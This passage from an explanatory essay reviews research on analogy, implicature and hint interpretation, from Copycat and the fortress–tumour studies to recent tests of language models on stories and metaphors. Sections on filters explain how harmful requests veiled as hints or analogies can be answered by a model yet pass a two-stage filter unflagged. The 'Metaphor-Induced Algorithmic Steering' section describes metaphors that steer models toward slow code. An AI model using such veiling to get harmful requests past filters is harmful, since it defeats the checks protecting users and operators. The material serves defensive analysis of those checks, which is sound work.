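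Those two answers seem perverse, but in other puzzles different people prefer different answers. For kji, most people answer lji. They see the string as abc running backwards, so they advance the first letter instead of the last. Others answer kjh, reading from left to right and moving the last letter back instead of forward. For xyz, Copycat's alphabet has no letter after z, and the defensible answers include xyd, xyy and wyz. The answer wyz treats xyz as a mirror image of abc, at the end of the alphabet instead of the beginning.

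A further example helps only if the rival rules give different results for it. Adding "pqr changes to pqs" would rule out ijd, but it would fit both the rule behind lji and the rule behind kjh. Adding "fed changes to ged" would leave only the rule behind lji, because the rule behind kjh gives fec.

Copycat builds its description of the strings through many small, partly random steps, so its answers vary from run to run. It keeps a "temperature" that starts at 100 and falls as the program finds more structure. Mitchell reports 1,000 runs on the string mrrjjj. Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times, replacing each letter in the last group with the next letter of the alphabet. It answered mrrjjjj only 42 times. That answer requires noticing that the group lengths 1, 2 and 3 form a sequence like abc, so the last length should become 4. The average final temperature was 43 for the common answer and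 21 for the rare one, so the rare answer came with a more coherent description of the puzzle.

The most obvious continuation and the most coherent one can differ, so an observer needs some idea of who the writer is to know what they meant. Somebody who typed the series in a hurry more likely meant mrrkkk, while somebody who designs puzzles more likely meant mrrjjjj.

### How a hint works

A hint gives no examples, so the hearer has to infer its meaning from the speaker's choice of words. In Grice's account of implicature, hearers assume that speakers are cooperative and follow certain maxims, roughly to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make sense of it. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech*, give the example "If you could pass the guacamole, that would be awesome." Taken literally,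 this is exaggerated praise for something that hasn't happened. Because the hearer could pass the guacamole, they infer that the speaker is asking them to.

Theorists have had trouble turning the maxims into exact predictions. Rational speech act models, which Goodman and Frank review in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, replace them with a calculation. In their example, one face has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker says "My friend has glasses", and her only alternative was "My friend has a hat". People tend to think the friend is the one with only glasses, although the sentence is also true of the face with a hat and glasses.

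The calculation starts from an imaginary listener who takes everything literally. On hearing "hat", this listener picks the face with both items. On hearing "glasses", the listener is split evenly between two faces. The speaker chooses her words according to how well they would guide this literal listener:

P_speaker(words | friend) ∝ P_literal(friend | words)^α

With α at 1, a speaker whose friend has both a hat and glasses says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three. If her friend has only glasses, she always says "glasses". The real listener then applies Bayes' rule. With equal priors, a listener who hears "glasses" should put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%, that the friend is the one with only glasses. If the speaker is more careful, with α at 4, the odds rise to 17 to 1.

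This inference depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said. If "glasses but no hat" were just as easy to say, a speaker whose friend has only glasses would prefer it, and would say plain "glasses" only one time in three. A speaker whose friend has both items would also say plain "glasses" one time in three, so the odds would drop to even and the hint would disappear.

Researchers usually list the alternative expressions and meanings by hand, which works for an example with three faces but not for ordinary conversation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models propose them instead in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives*. The proposals worked well in the calculations. The language models did worse when they rated the alternatives by a linguist's formal criteria than when they gave intuitive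 judgements.

People are also limited in how many rounds of reasoning they do about another person. According to Goodman and Frank, most participants in several experiments did no better than chance on puzzles that required more rounds. In a more complex task, about 15% showed signs of deeper reasoning.

### Why the speaker can deny it

Grice's theory assumes cooperation, but people also hint because they don't know whose side the listener is on. Pinker and colleagues model a driver who faces a traffic ticket and considers offering the officer a bribe. Let b be the cost of the bribe, t the higher cost of the ticket, a the still higher cost of an arrest, and q the share of officers who are honest. The expected costs are:

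- Silence: t
- A hint: q·t + (1 − q)·b
- A blunt offer: q·a + (1 − q)·b

The hint is cheapest whenever there are officers of both kinds. A corrupt officer accepts it, and an honest one merely writes the ticket.

A veiled bribe is the driver's best choice only if a corrupt officer would act on a vaguer remark than an honest officer would. If both reacted identically, in proportion to how direct the remark was, the best choice would always be to say nothing or to offer the bribe openly. Pinker and colleagues argue that the officers react differently because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks and a failed arrest harms an honest officer.

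A chatbot and its filter may differ in a similar way. The model can answer on its best guess, since a wrong guess usually has minor consequences. A filter that has to keep its false positive rate low needs stronger evidence before it blocks anything. Some requests will fall between the two thresholds, clear enough for the model to answer but too ambiguous for the filter to block. The comparison is imperfect, because a filter's decisions don't have to be proved in court, and its operator can lower the threshold by accepting more false alarms.

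People hint even when nobody is fooled. Pinker and colleagues suggest that a plain statement creates common knowledge, where both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A hint doesn't create it. When Barb tells Alan that she has to work, he may realise that she doesn't want to go to the party, and she may suspect that he has realised, but he can't be sure that she suspects. Deniability in such cases, they write, "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible", so Barb and Alan can both carry on as if work were the reason.

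Experiments suggest that denial protects speakers less than this implies. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, gave 507 people stories such as one in which Tommy tells Thelma that he was in the laundry room. She later learns that he spent the afternoon with Sara. In some versions he then denies having said that he was doing his laundry, and explains that he was showing Sara how to use the washing machine. Participants blamed speakers more if they had a motive to mislead, but denial did not significantly change how much they blamed them. In a second experiment, with 752 people, participants were more willing than expected to reinterpret the original remark once they learned that its apparent meaning was false, whether or not the speaker had a motive to mislead. Because these stories were about misleading answers, the results may not fully apply to requests.

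### When an observer can be confident

Structural alignment and the Bayesian account both explain how a gap can be filled from a pattern. Structural alignment requires a parallel case, though a single detailed one may be enough. The Bayesian account can work without a parallel case, but it requires a set of candidate rules with prior probabilities, and more examples can't lead to a rule outside that set.

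Tenenbaum and a colleague later proposed that the size principle could explain alignment too, with people preferring to match relations because relations are more specific than the features of objects. Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, objected that many important relations are very common. She asked 19 people whether "blacksmith repairing horseshoe" was more like "blacksmith having lunch" or "electrician repairing heater". Fifteen chose the electrician, although repairing is common and blacksmiths are rare. The test was small, but its result is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on rarity. Gentner also suggested that comparison could supply the candidate rules that Bayesian models take for granted. That seems the most useful way to combine the two accounts. The comparison with a rose suggests several things that "pruning" an essay might mean, and priors help to choose among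 them.

The accounts also differ on when an observer can be sure of an unstated goal. If the observer infers the goal by alignment, confidence should be high when one mapping has much more connected structure than its rivals and its inference fits the known facts about the target. More examples may not help. For a series, under the Bayesian account, confidence should rise steeply with each example if the best rule is much narrower than the next best, and faster still if the observer knows that somebody chose the examples to make a point. For a hint, confidence depends on whether a speaker with a different goal would have used other words. An observer who doesn't know what those words would have been, or who sees the hint without the conversation around it, should be less sure than the person it was meant for.

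Even strong evidence may leave a harmful goal unlikely if such goals are rare. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example of false alarms, the odds against any one request being harmful are about 10,000 to 1. If a series then favoured a harmful goal over a harmless one by 4,800 to 1, as strongly as 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour powers of two over even numbers, the probability that the request was harmful would still be only about one in three.

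## What experiments on people show about noticing relations

In the theories so far, the reader already has the relevant cases in mind and is trying to connect them. Usually, though, people have to notice for themselves which of the things they know are relevant. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied this by giving people a useful parallel and recording whether they use it.

### The fortress and the tumour

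*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and can't operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. People rarely think of this. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants did, both after prompting.

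The parallel was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but a large force on any of them would set off mines. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and converge on the fortress together. The fortress story is the base, the tumour problem is the target, and the converging rays are a candidate inference.

People who knew they were supposed to use the story did well. In one experiment, 76% of 47 people who read the story gave a complete or partial solution, compared with 8% of 50 people who read no story. A variant in which the general splits up his troops for a parade, so that the whole country can see it, helped less (49%). The general makes the same manoeuvre, but he isn't trying to overcome anything, so his problem no longer resembles the doctor's.

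An analogy could also lead people towards a bad answer. When the general in the story dug a tunnel instead, 80% of readers suggested operating or inserting a tube to clear a path for the rays, compared with 43% of the other participants. Operating is impossible under the terms of the puzzle. The groups were small, and the percentages include ideas that people later rejected.

In another experiment, participants memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the fortress story in the middle. They then tried the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 people who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one or how it applied, 11 found the converging-rays solution. Only three of the 15 who weren't told did, and two of those gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 had noticed the parallel. Memory can't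 explain the gap, since the two groups recalled about 32 and 34 of the fortress story's 43 statements.

Removing the two irrelevant stories helped somewhat. In a final experiment, 43% of 37 people solved the puzzle before getting a hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Twenty of them had already spent ten minutes on the puzzle when they read and memorised the fortress story, which contained an analogous solution. Most of them didn't make the connection until Gick and Holyoak told them to use the story. Bauernschmidt later replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

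This matters for any comparison between people and filters. Someone labelling test prompts as harmful or harmless knows to look for harm, which is a kind of hint. They might do worse if they came across the same prompt while doing something else.

### The hawk stories

Someone who fails to solve a puzzle may have failed to remember a useful case, or may have failed at another step. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) tested two of the steps separately. They asked people what each new story reminded them of, and then how good the matches were.

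In the second of their four experiments, 36 students read 32 short stories, 12 of them fillers. One story, mentioned earlier as a test of SME, was about Karla the hawk, who gives feathers to a hunter after he shoots at her and misses. He then promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week later, the students read 20 new stories, each matching one of the originals in one of four ways, and wrote down any original that came to mind. The new stories used synonyms where possible to keep students from recognizing a match by its repeated words.

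Other groups rated the pairs from 1 to 5 for soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other, and for similarity, meaning general resemblance. The examples in the table are the four versions of the hawk story, but the figures are averages over all 20 sets.

| New story | What it shares with the original | Originals recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
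| An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who has attacked her, and he promises to stop | Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| A country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises to stop | Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
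| A country sells a neighbour a computer in return for a promise, and the neighbour later uses such computers to guide its missiles | Events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Similar characters made people four to six times as likely to recall the original story, while a shared plot made hardly any difference. A shared plot did raise ratings of soundness, which similar characters hardly affected. Across the 80 pairs, the correlation between soundness and recall was practically zero (0.008). Students who had done the recall task gave much the same soundness ratings as everyone else, so they rated many of the matches they had recalled most easily as poor.

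A shared plot can sometimes help remind people of an earlier story. In the first experiment, people recalled 44% of the original stories from analogies, compared with 25% from stories that shared only events. They recalled far more, 78%, from stories that shared both characters and events. In the third experiment, people recalled more even from stories that shared characters but almost no events (17%) than from analogies (7%).

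The students still remembered the plots after a week, but they needed familiar characters to recall them. Gentner and colleagues tested this by showing people two new stories and asking which better matched one they had read. When both new stories had characters like the original's, people chose the one with the right plot 82% of the time. When neither did, they chose correctly 55% of the time, which is no better than chance.

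The sponge analogy from earlier puts the chalk and the wine side by side, so a reader only has to align them, which people do well. To recognise that the question amounts to a request on last month's list of forbidden requests, the reader has to retrieve the second case from memory. The hawk results suggest that people would often fail to do this if the two cases were about different topics. So a person could understand an analogy and still not connect it with a rule that forbids the request.

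### Why later experiments disagree

Critics objected that memorising odd stories in a laboratory is unlike everyday thinking. According to Gentner, people produced many more analogies when they had to argue for something than when they had to recall stories. But they may have invented those analogies on the spot. Trench and Minervino addressed this in 2015 by using popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They gave participants a new situation with the same structure as a scene from one of the films and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of people used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't.

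In 2017 and 2020, Raynal, Clément and Sander raised a more specific objection, that the hawk experiments hadn't separated surface similarity from structural similarity. In the version where the eagle dies, she gives an attacker something he wants in return for a promise, just as Karla does. The two plots diverge only at the end, so recalling one from the other might depend partly on shared relations.

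They wrote new stories to avoid this. In one, a pizza maker finds that a rival has parked nearby and gives him advice about his dough. The grateful rival moves his truck elsewhere. In the analogous story, two girls competed for the same boy. The surface match was about two pizza makers in Italian suits who later put on German clothes and sold sausages. People recalled 80% of the analogies, nearly four times as many as the surface matches. According to the University of Geneva's *The hidden depth of memory*, people rely on surface clues only when they don't know enough to do better.

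Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, thought the new stories were an overcorrection. The sausage story shared a couple of objects with the pizza story but none of its events, which made it a much weaker surface match than the dying eagle. They therefore tested both strong and weak surface matches, none of which shared any of the plot.

In one of their stories, stingy Andrea fixes an oven door with a latch until she can afford a repairman, and never calls him. In the analogy, a professor has a textbook translated by machine until he can hire an expert, and never hires one. In the strong surface match, which shared both objects and events with Andrea's story, thrifty Natalie pays an electrician and then uses what she learned from watching him to mend the lid of a mixer. In the weak surface match, Sophie keeps her savings in a mixer,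 and an electrician calls while she is counting them. Each participant studied the analogy together with one of the surface matches, so the two competed in memory.

| | Strong surface match against analogy | Weak surface match against analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Closer analogies | 96% against 53% | 59% against 76% |
| More distant analogies | 97% against 28% | 72% against 71% |

Each comparison involved 30 students. The strong surface matches did much better than the analogies, but the weak ones did no better. The 17-point difference in favour of the closer analogies narrowly missed statistical significance.

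Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each team counted as a surface match. The distance between the subjects of the stories also matters. The professor's translation is further from an oven door than the story it replaced, in which a goalkeeper mends her gloves with rubber bands. The testing conditions differed too. Trench and colleagues tested people after a short break rather than a week, and had them write the stories out first, which they suggest may have raised recall of every kind.

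Strong surface matches were better reminders than analogies, but they also had twice as much in common with the new story. If an analogy shared five relations with the new story, the strong match shared five objects and five relations. The weak match shared only five objects, which makes it a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the analogy. It is therefore hard to conclude that surface similarity is intrinsically a better reminder than structure. In practice, though, a case on the same topic usually shares both objects and events, so it would normally have the advantage.

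Raynal and Sander have since proposed a model called ADAPTER, in which mental categories drive retrieval. AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?* reports that they want teaching tools that introduce new categories, so that pupils form deeper connections. The other camp recommends something close to this, though the two camps still disagree about how retrieval normally works.

### A cheap search before a careful one

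People care about structure when they judge a match, but their memories search by something else. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, suggest that this is because aligning a new case with everything a person remembers would take too much computation. Their model, whose name stands for "many are called but few are chosen", searches memory in two stages.

The first stage, MAC, ignores structure. It reduces each description to a content vector, which is a list of the concepts in it and how often each occurs. To compare a new case p with a stored case m, it multiplies their counts for each concept and adds up the results:

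score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + …

MAC passes on the stored case with the highest score and any others within 10% of it. The second stage, FAC, uses SME to align each of these cases with the new one, then keeps the best match and any others within 10% of it.

Suppose the new case is removing red wine from a tablecloth, and memory holds two others: pulling a tablecloth out from under red wine, and wiping chalk off a blackboard. The new case and the tablecloth trick each contain REMOVE, WINE and TABLECLOTH once, so the trick scores 3. The blackboard case shares only REMOVE, so it scores 1 and MAC discards it. SME would have matched the chalk with the wine and the blackboard with the tablecloth, but it never receives the blackboard case.

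The vectors count concepts, and "remove" and "take off" could count as the same one, so this isn't quite lexical detection. But MAC has no information about who does what to whom, so the trick scores as highly as an exact copy of the new case would.

Gentner and colleagues tested the model on nine of their story sets. They stored all four variants of each story, 36 in total, and used each of the nine originals as a new case:

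| Kind of match | Passed by MAC | Kept by FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Characters and events | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Events and plot (analogies) | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Events only | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The model's results follow the same order as the students'. FAC normally ranks an analogy above a surface match, but MAC had already discarded six of the nine analogies. The test is limited because the researchers wrote the formal descriptions themselves and the model reproduces only the order of the results. The model also always retrieves something, whereas people often recall nothing. A rival model, ARCS, did worse on the hawk story. It ranked the surface match well below the literal one, although people recall the two about equally often.

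MAC/FAC may also partly explain the later dispute. Its count of shared concepts would favour a story that shares five objects and five relations over one that shares only five relations, and it would penalise distant analogies whose relations are similar but not identical. This is only a plausible explanation, because those experiments don't seem to have been designed to test it.

### A cheap filter before an expensive one

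Forbus and his co-authors were modelling memory, but a company that screens requests also has to limit computation. It can run a simple filter on everything and send only suspicious requests to a checker that needs more computation. The model suggests a weakness in this arrangement, since the checker can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses.

Suppose the first filter forwards 95% of plainly stated harmful requests but only 30% of those conveyed by analogy. If the checker recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives, the whole system catches about 86% of the plainly stated requests and 27% of those conveyed by analogy. Even a perfect checker would raise the second figure only to 30%. Improving the first filter would help much more, as would lowering its threshold, though a lower threshold would give the checker more work.

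An operator might not notice the problem. The checker would catch 90% of both kinds of harmful request forwarded to it, and because few of those would be analogies, the operator could conclude that analogies are rare. Sending a random sample of unflagged requests to the checker could reveal the misses, but harmful requests may be too scarce for this to work well. At the earlier rate of 100 in a million, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one harmful request. Testing the initial filter directly on harmful requests written in several forms would be more informative.

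Like MAC, an activation probe takes little compute, but the activations it uses could contain information about relations that MAC's list of concepts lacks. Experiments on probes would be needed to show whether they use that information.

### What makes relations easier to notice

People can get better at recalling cases with a matching structure. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Laura Novick in which expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. Like the novices, the experts often thought of superficially similar problems first, but they rejected them more quickly.

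Comparing cases also helps. In a 1983 follow-up to the fortress experiments, participants read two parallel stories before trying the tumour puzzle. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who wrote a better description of what the stories had in common were more likely to transfer the solution. According to Gentner and colleagues, Catrambone and Holyoak's own work found an improvement when people had to compare two cases but not when they only read both.

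Third, it helps to have a name for the relation. Jamrozik and Gentner found that relational labels help people retrieve cases that share relations but not topics. In her overview, Gentner adds that learning a field's technical terms may help experts develop their schemas. MAC/FAC can explain why labels help. If a person thinks of both the general's plan and the doctor's as "convergence", that concept appears in both content vectors, so even a search that ignores structure can find the match.

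The same method might work for a filter. If each request were first described in a standard vocabulary of relations, a simple comparison could match the sponge question with a ban on stain removal. But choosing the right label for an unfamiliar analogy requires understanding it, so the labelling step would take much of the compute that the simpler comparison saved.

### Inferences that people remember as statements

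People can also fail to notice that they have drawn an inference. Blanchette and Dunbar reported in 2002 that people who had read an analogy sometimes later mistook its inferences for statements in the text. Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen (2005) describe this as the "unwitting insertion" of inferences into memory. In the tumour experiments, people didn't connect the two cases at all, whereas here they connect them so readily that they lose track of which facts the text gave and which they supplied.

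This makes memory a poor guide to how explicit a request was. Somebody who read "A gardener prunes a rose so that it flowers more. Do that for my essay" might later report in good faith that the user had asked for the weak passages to be cut. A moderator deciding whether a user stated a harmful aim or only implied it should therefore reread the text.

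## How well language models infer relations and unstated aims

A harmful goal conveyed by analogy is dangerous only if the model can work out what the user means, and a filter built from a language model must also work this out to catch the goal. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well models can do this.

### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave OpenAI's GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem: word pairs, strings of letters, grids of digits and short stories. Without worked examples, GPT-3 often did as well as people or better, except on the stories. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Keshav Kabra and colleagues, 2025) reports that people picked the analogous story about 85% of the time, and gives GPT-3's score as 67% in one place and 75% in another. GPT-3 had more trouble when the two stories were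 about different subjects.

Lewis and Mitchell responded in 2024 by altering the tasks. GPT-4 chose the right story 89% of the time when that story came first and 61% when it came second, while the order made no difference to people. When they reworded the right story to look less like the original, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. The order effect is the more damaging result because an answer's position has nothing to do with the analogy.

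Inani and colleagues then tested newer models, putting the right story first in half of the runs. They used 18 problems from the same research as the story of Karla the hawk. In one, Percy the mockingbird sings for a squirrel, hoping for some seeds, and she refuses because he is a terrible singer. Both possible answers are about Sam, who gives his mother a present from Tibet, hoping for a loan. The answers describe nearly the same events and differ only in why she refuses. In the right one she refuses because the present is junk, and in the wrong one because he has been wasting his time while she worked.

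| | Plain question | After writing hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The models did better when they first wrote themselves hints about the stories. Part of this gain may come from the order of the stories, because the template for writing the hints listed the right story first, and GPT-4 had done best in Lewis and Mitchell's test when the right story came first.

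The larger models matched people's average score, but they didn't make the same mistakes. Only GPT-4o mini, when given the plain question, tended to do badly on the same problems as people (r = 0.53). The models did much worse than people on four problems, including Percy's. Inani and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost track of why the mother was disappointed. Another possible explanation is that the wrong answer resembles the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant turns away a grasshopper who sang all summer. A model trained on many copies of the fable might choose its moral over the moral of the story it was given.

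A much cruder method did nearly as well. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the answer whose list was closer to the original story's. This was right for 14 of the 18 problems, although the right and wrong answers got very similar scores. The stories also come from research published in 1993, so the newer models may have seen them in training. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the plots.

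### Where ability stands in late 2026

Models have since become far better at working out a rule from examples. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the result that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

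ARC-AGI-3 tests the inference of unstated aims more directly, because it puts the solver in small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize reported that the leading models scored under 1% when it launched the test in March 2026. In the November results, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

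These puzzles contain no stories or figures of speech, and the evidence on how models handle those is less up to date. Donvito and Lieto, in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026), found no systematic assessment of models as recent as GPT 5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Most of the experiments below used older models, so they are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes a model can make than to how often the best current models make them.

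### Choosing between two parallels

The fortress experiments gave people one useful story. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) made the task harder by giving 199 business students and GPT-4 two stories, only one of which fitted the problem they had to solve.

One story was the tumour puzzle and its solution, converging radiation beams. The other was about shipwrecked sailors who believed that dolphins had pushed them to safety. Dolphins push people in all directions, but only the sailors pushed towards land came back to tell the story. The radiation story matched a problem about a factory whose supplies were too much for either the roads or the railway alone. The dolphin story matched a problem about a training course. Volunteers who disliked the course dropped out, and those who finished it reported a 23% rise in productivity.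 When the company made everyone take the course, productivity fell by 8%.

After a first attempt, the solvers got a hint that they could use one of the stories. The table shows how often they then said they had used each one.

| | Story fitted the problem | Story didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, radiation story | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Students, radiation story | 12 of 46 | 6 of 46 |
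| Students, dolphin story | 18 of 46 | 6 of 46 |

Puranam and colleagues describe GPT-4 as having perfect recall and poor precision (the share of its choices that were right). It named both stories almost every time, which gives perfect recall and about 50% precision without any judgement. The students missed most of the useful parallels, but when they named a story, it was right 67% to 75% of the time.

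GPT-4 was still much better at solving the problems. With the hint, it solved both in every run, while 9% of the students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the training problem. Without the hint, GPT-4 solved the factory problem in 1 of 15 runs, so it depended on being told to look for a parallel even more than the people in the fortress experiments did. It solved the training problem in 14 of 15 runs without the hint and never mentioned using the dolphins. It may already have known about this kind of statistical error.

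GPT-4 and the students also made different kinds of errors. Most of GPT-4's false analogies rested on surface similarity. In one, it connected the dolphins with the coastal factory because both involved the sea, and proposed carrying goods by underwater drone. The students more often transferred the wrong causal pattern. One compared the training course to a single strong beam that cures the tumour but damages the tissue around it. The structural parallel is real, but it doesn't explain why the pilot had looked so good.

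A filter that asks a language model whether a request contains a hidden analogy gives the model a similar hint. If the model behaved as GPT-4 did here, it would report one in nearly every request.

### How much surface features explain

Surface similarity may also inflate models' scores on metaphor. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether seven open models could tell if one sentence followed from another when the answer depended on understanding a metaphor. They then had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally and ran the tests again.

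The best model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, found the literal versions harder than the metaphorical ones on all five sets of sentences, the opposite of what one would expect if metaphors were hard for it. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to wording. In most of the sets, the paired sentences originally differed by only a word or two, and the literal rewriting reduced this overlap, which they measured by counting how many characters one would have to change to turn the first sentence into the second.

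| Test set | Characters to change, with metaphor | Accuracy | Characters to change, literal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4% | 24 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0% | 35 | 87.6% |
| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5% | 37 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2% | 36 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5% | 108 | 88.6% |

The two sets with the most overlap have the highest scores, as this explanation predicts. But Meta4XNLI has by far the least overlap and still has the third-highest score. It is also the only set made from naturally occurring sentences, so it is the most relevant to real requests.

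Some of the literal versions were faulty too. Command R+ rewrote a sentence calling a woman Chanel's muse to say that she had worked as a model, but the test still expected the answer that she was a muse, so Qwen's sensible answer counted as an error. Other rewritten sentences still contained metaphors.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that surface features affect models' performance more than metaphor does. Their results show that high scores on datasets made by swapping words are poor evidence of understanding, but not that the models failed to understand the metaphors. Word overlap and accuracy could fall together for other reasons, including bad paraphrases.

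### A metaphor that changed a program

A stronger test is whether a metaphor changes what a model does. Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless programming tasks in *Metaphor-Induced Algorithmic Steering*. They added a short guidance note to each task and checked whether the model switched from an efficient method to a slow one that the note never mentioned.

In one example, the task was about microbiology. Without a note, the model wrote a program that stores partial results and reuses them. When given a note describing good laboratory practice, such as going back to the whole specimen instead of trusting a summary, the model applied that advice to its code and wrote a program that checks every possibility from scratch. In the terms used earlier, the laboratory is the base, the program is the target, and "go back to the full original" is the relation that carried over.

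Hu and colleagues first chose tasks that the models reliably solved with an efficient method when given no note. They then had an automated system write notes, test them on one model and revise those that failed. A separate check rejected notes that were implausible or revealed the slow method. For comparison, they produced literal notes that described a preference for a way of working. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model used a slower method in at least one of three or five attempts.

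| | Metaphorical notes | Literal notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, programs (90 tasks) | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek, programs (73 tasks) | 43.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma, programs (77 tasks) | 28.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen, database queries (93 tasks) | 44.1% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek, database queries (18 tasks) | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Single attempts at the programming tasks succeeded less often, 23% to 35% of the time with metaphorical notes and 3% to 10% with literal ones. These notes came from a deliberate search for ones that worked, so an ordinary metaphor in an ordinary request would probably have much less effect. The literal notes are also a weak comparison, because the search discarded any that named the slow method, and a plain order to use that method would presumably have worked nearly every time.

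The notes could also have slowed the programs by distracting the model, without any analogy. Hu and colleagues therefore checked whether the successful cases followed the procedure that the metaphor described. They did in 90.9% of cases for Gemma and 78.4% for Qwen, but only 21.9% for DeepSeek. The metaphorical notes slowed DeepSeek's programs most often, but most of its failures seem to have had some cause other than the analogy. The evidence that the models took a procedure from the metaphor is therefore good only for Gemma and Qwen.

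Hu and colleagues also asked Qwen to inspect the notes before any programming took place, and it recognised metaphors more easily than it predicted their effects. It identified all 90 metaphorical notes as metaphors or analogies. It said that 70 of them would make the program less efficient, and said the same of only 2 of 180 harmless notes. Some of the 20 apparent misses may have been correct, because the test assumed that every metaphorical note would have an effect, and in the main experiment such notes slowed Qwen on fewer than half of the tasks.

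### Indirect and incomplete instructions

Users also leave ordinary aims unstated, as when somebody who wants help fixing a laptop writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing." Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 such messages for *Implicature in Interaction*. Some implied a request for information, some implied a request for guidance, and some mainly expressed a feeling. They compared the label each model gave a message with the label that most of 51 people chose.

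GPT-4o agreed with people on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 on 15. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, the number expected from guessing among three labels. People all chose the same label for at least one message, but only 43% chose the most common label for the most ambiguous one, so GPT-4o may have done about as well as one could reasonably expect.

In a second experiment, 84 people rated answers to the same messages. They rated answers as more relevant and better when the model had also received a short description of the implied aim. The improvement did not differ significantly between models, even though GPT-4o had been good at identifying the aims when asked. So a model that can identify an implied aim may not make full use of it when it answers.

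Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, found a similar gap in GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models followed instructions for building with coloured blocks, some of which were incomplete. After "Stack three blue blocks", the speaker might say "Then stack two blocks to the left" without giving a colour. The natural inference is that these should be blue too. Such inferences were always right for a speaker called Pia but wrong in 8 of 12 cases for another called Lisa. The models could learn this difference because they saw the intended structure after each attempt.

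All three models filled the gaps without being told to. With Pia, they made the expected inference in 89% to 98% of cases. On a confidence scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 rated its answers to Lisa's incomplete instructions 0.6 points lower than its answers to Pia's. The difference was 0.28 points for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. None of the models gave lower ratings for Lisa's complete instructions, so they had correctly identified her omissions as the problem.

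In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 10, and a question cost 5. If p is the probability that the natural inference is right, then on average

guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

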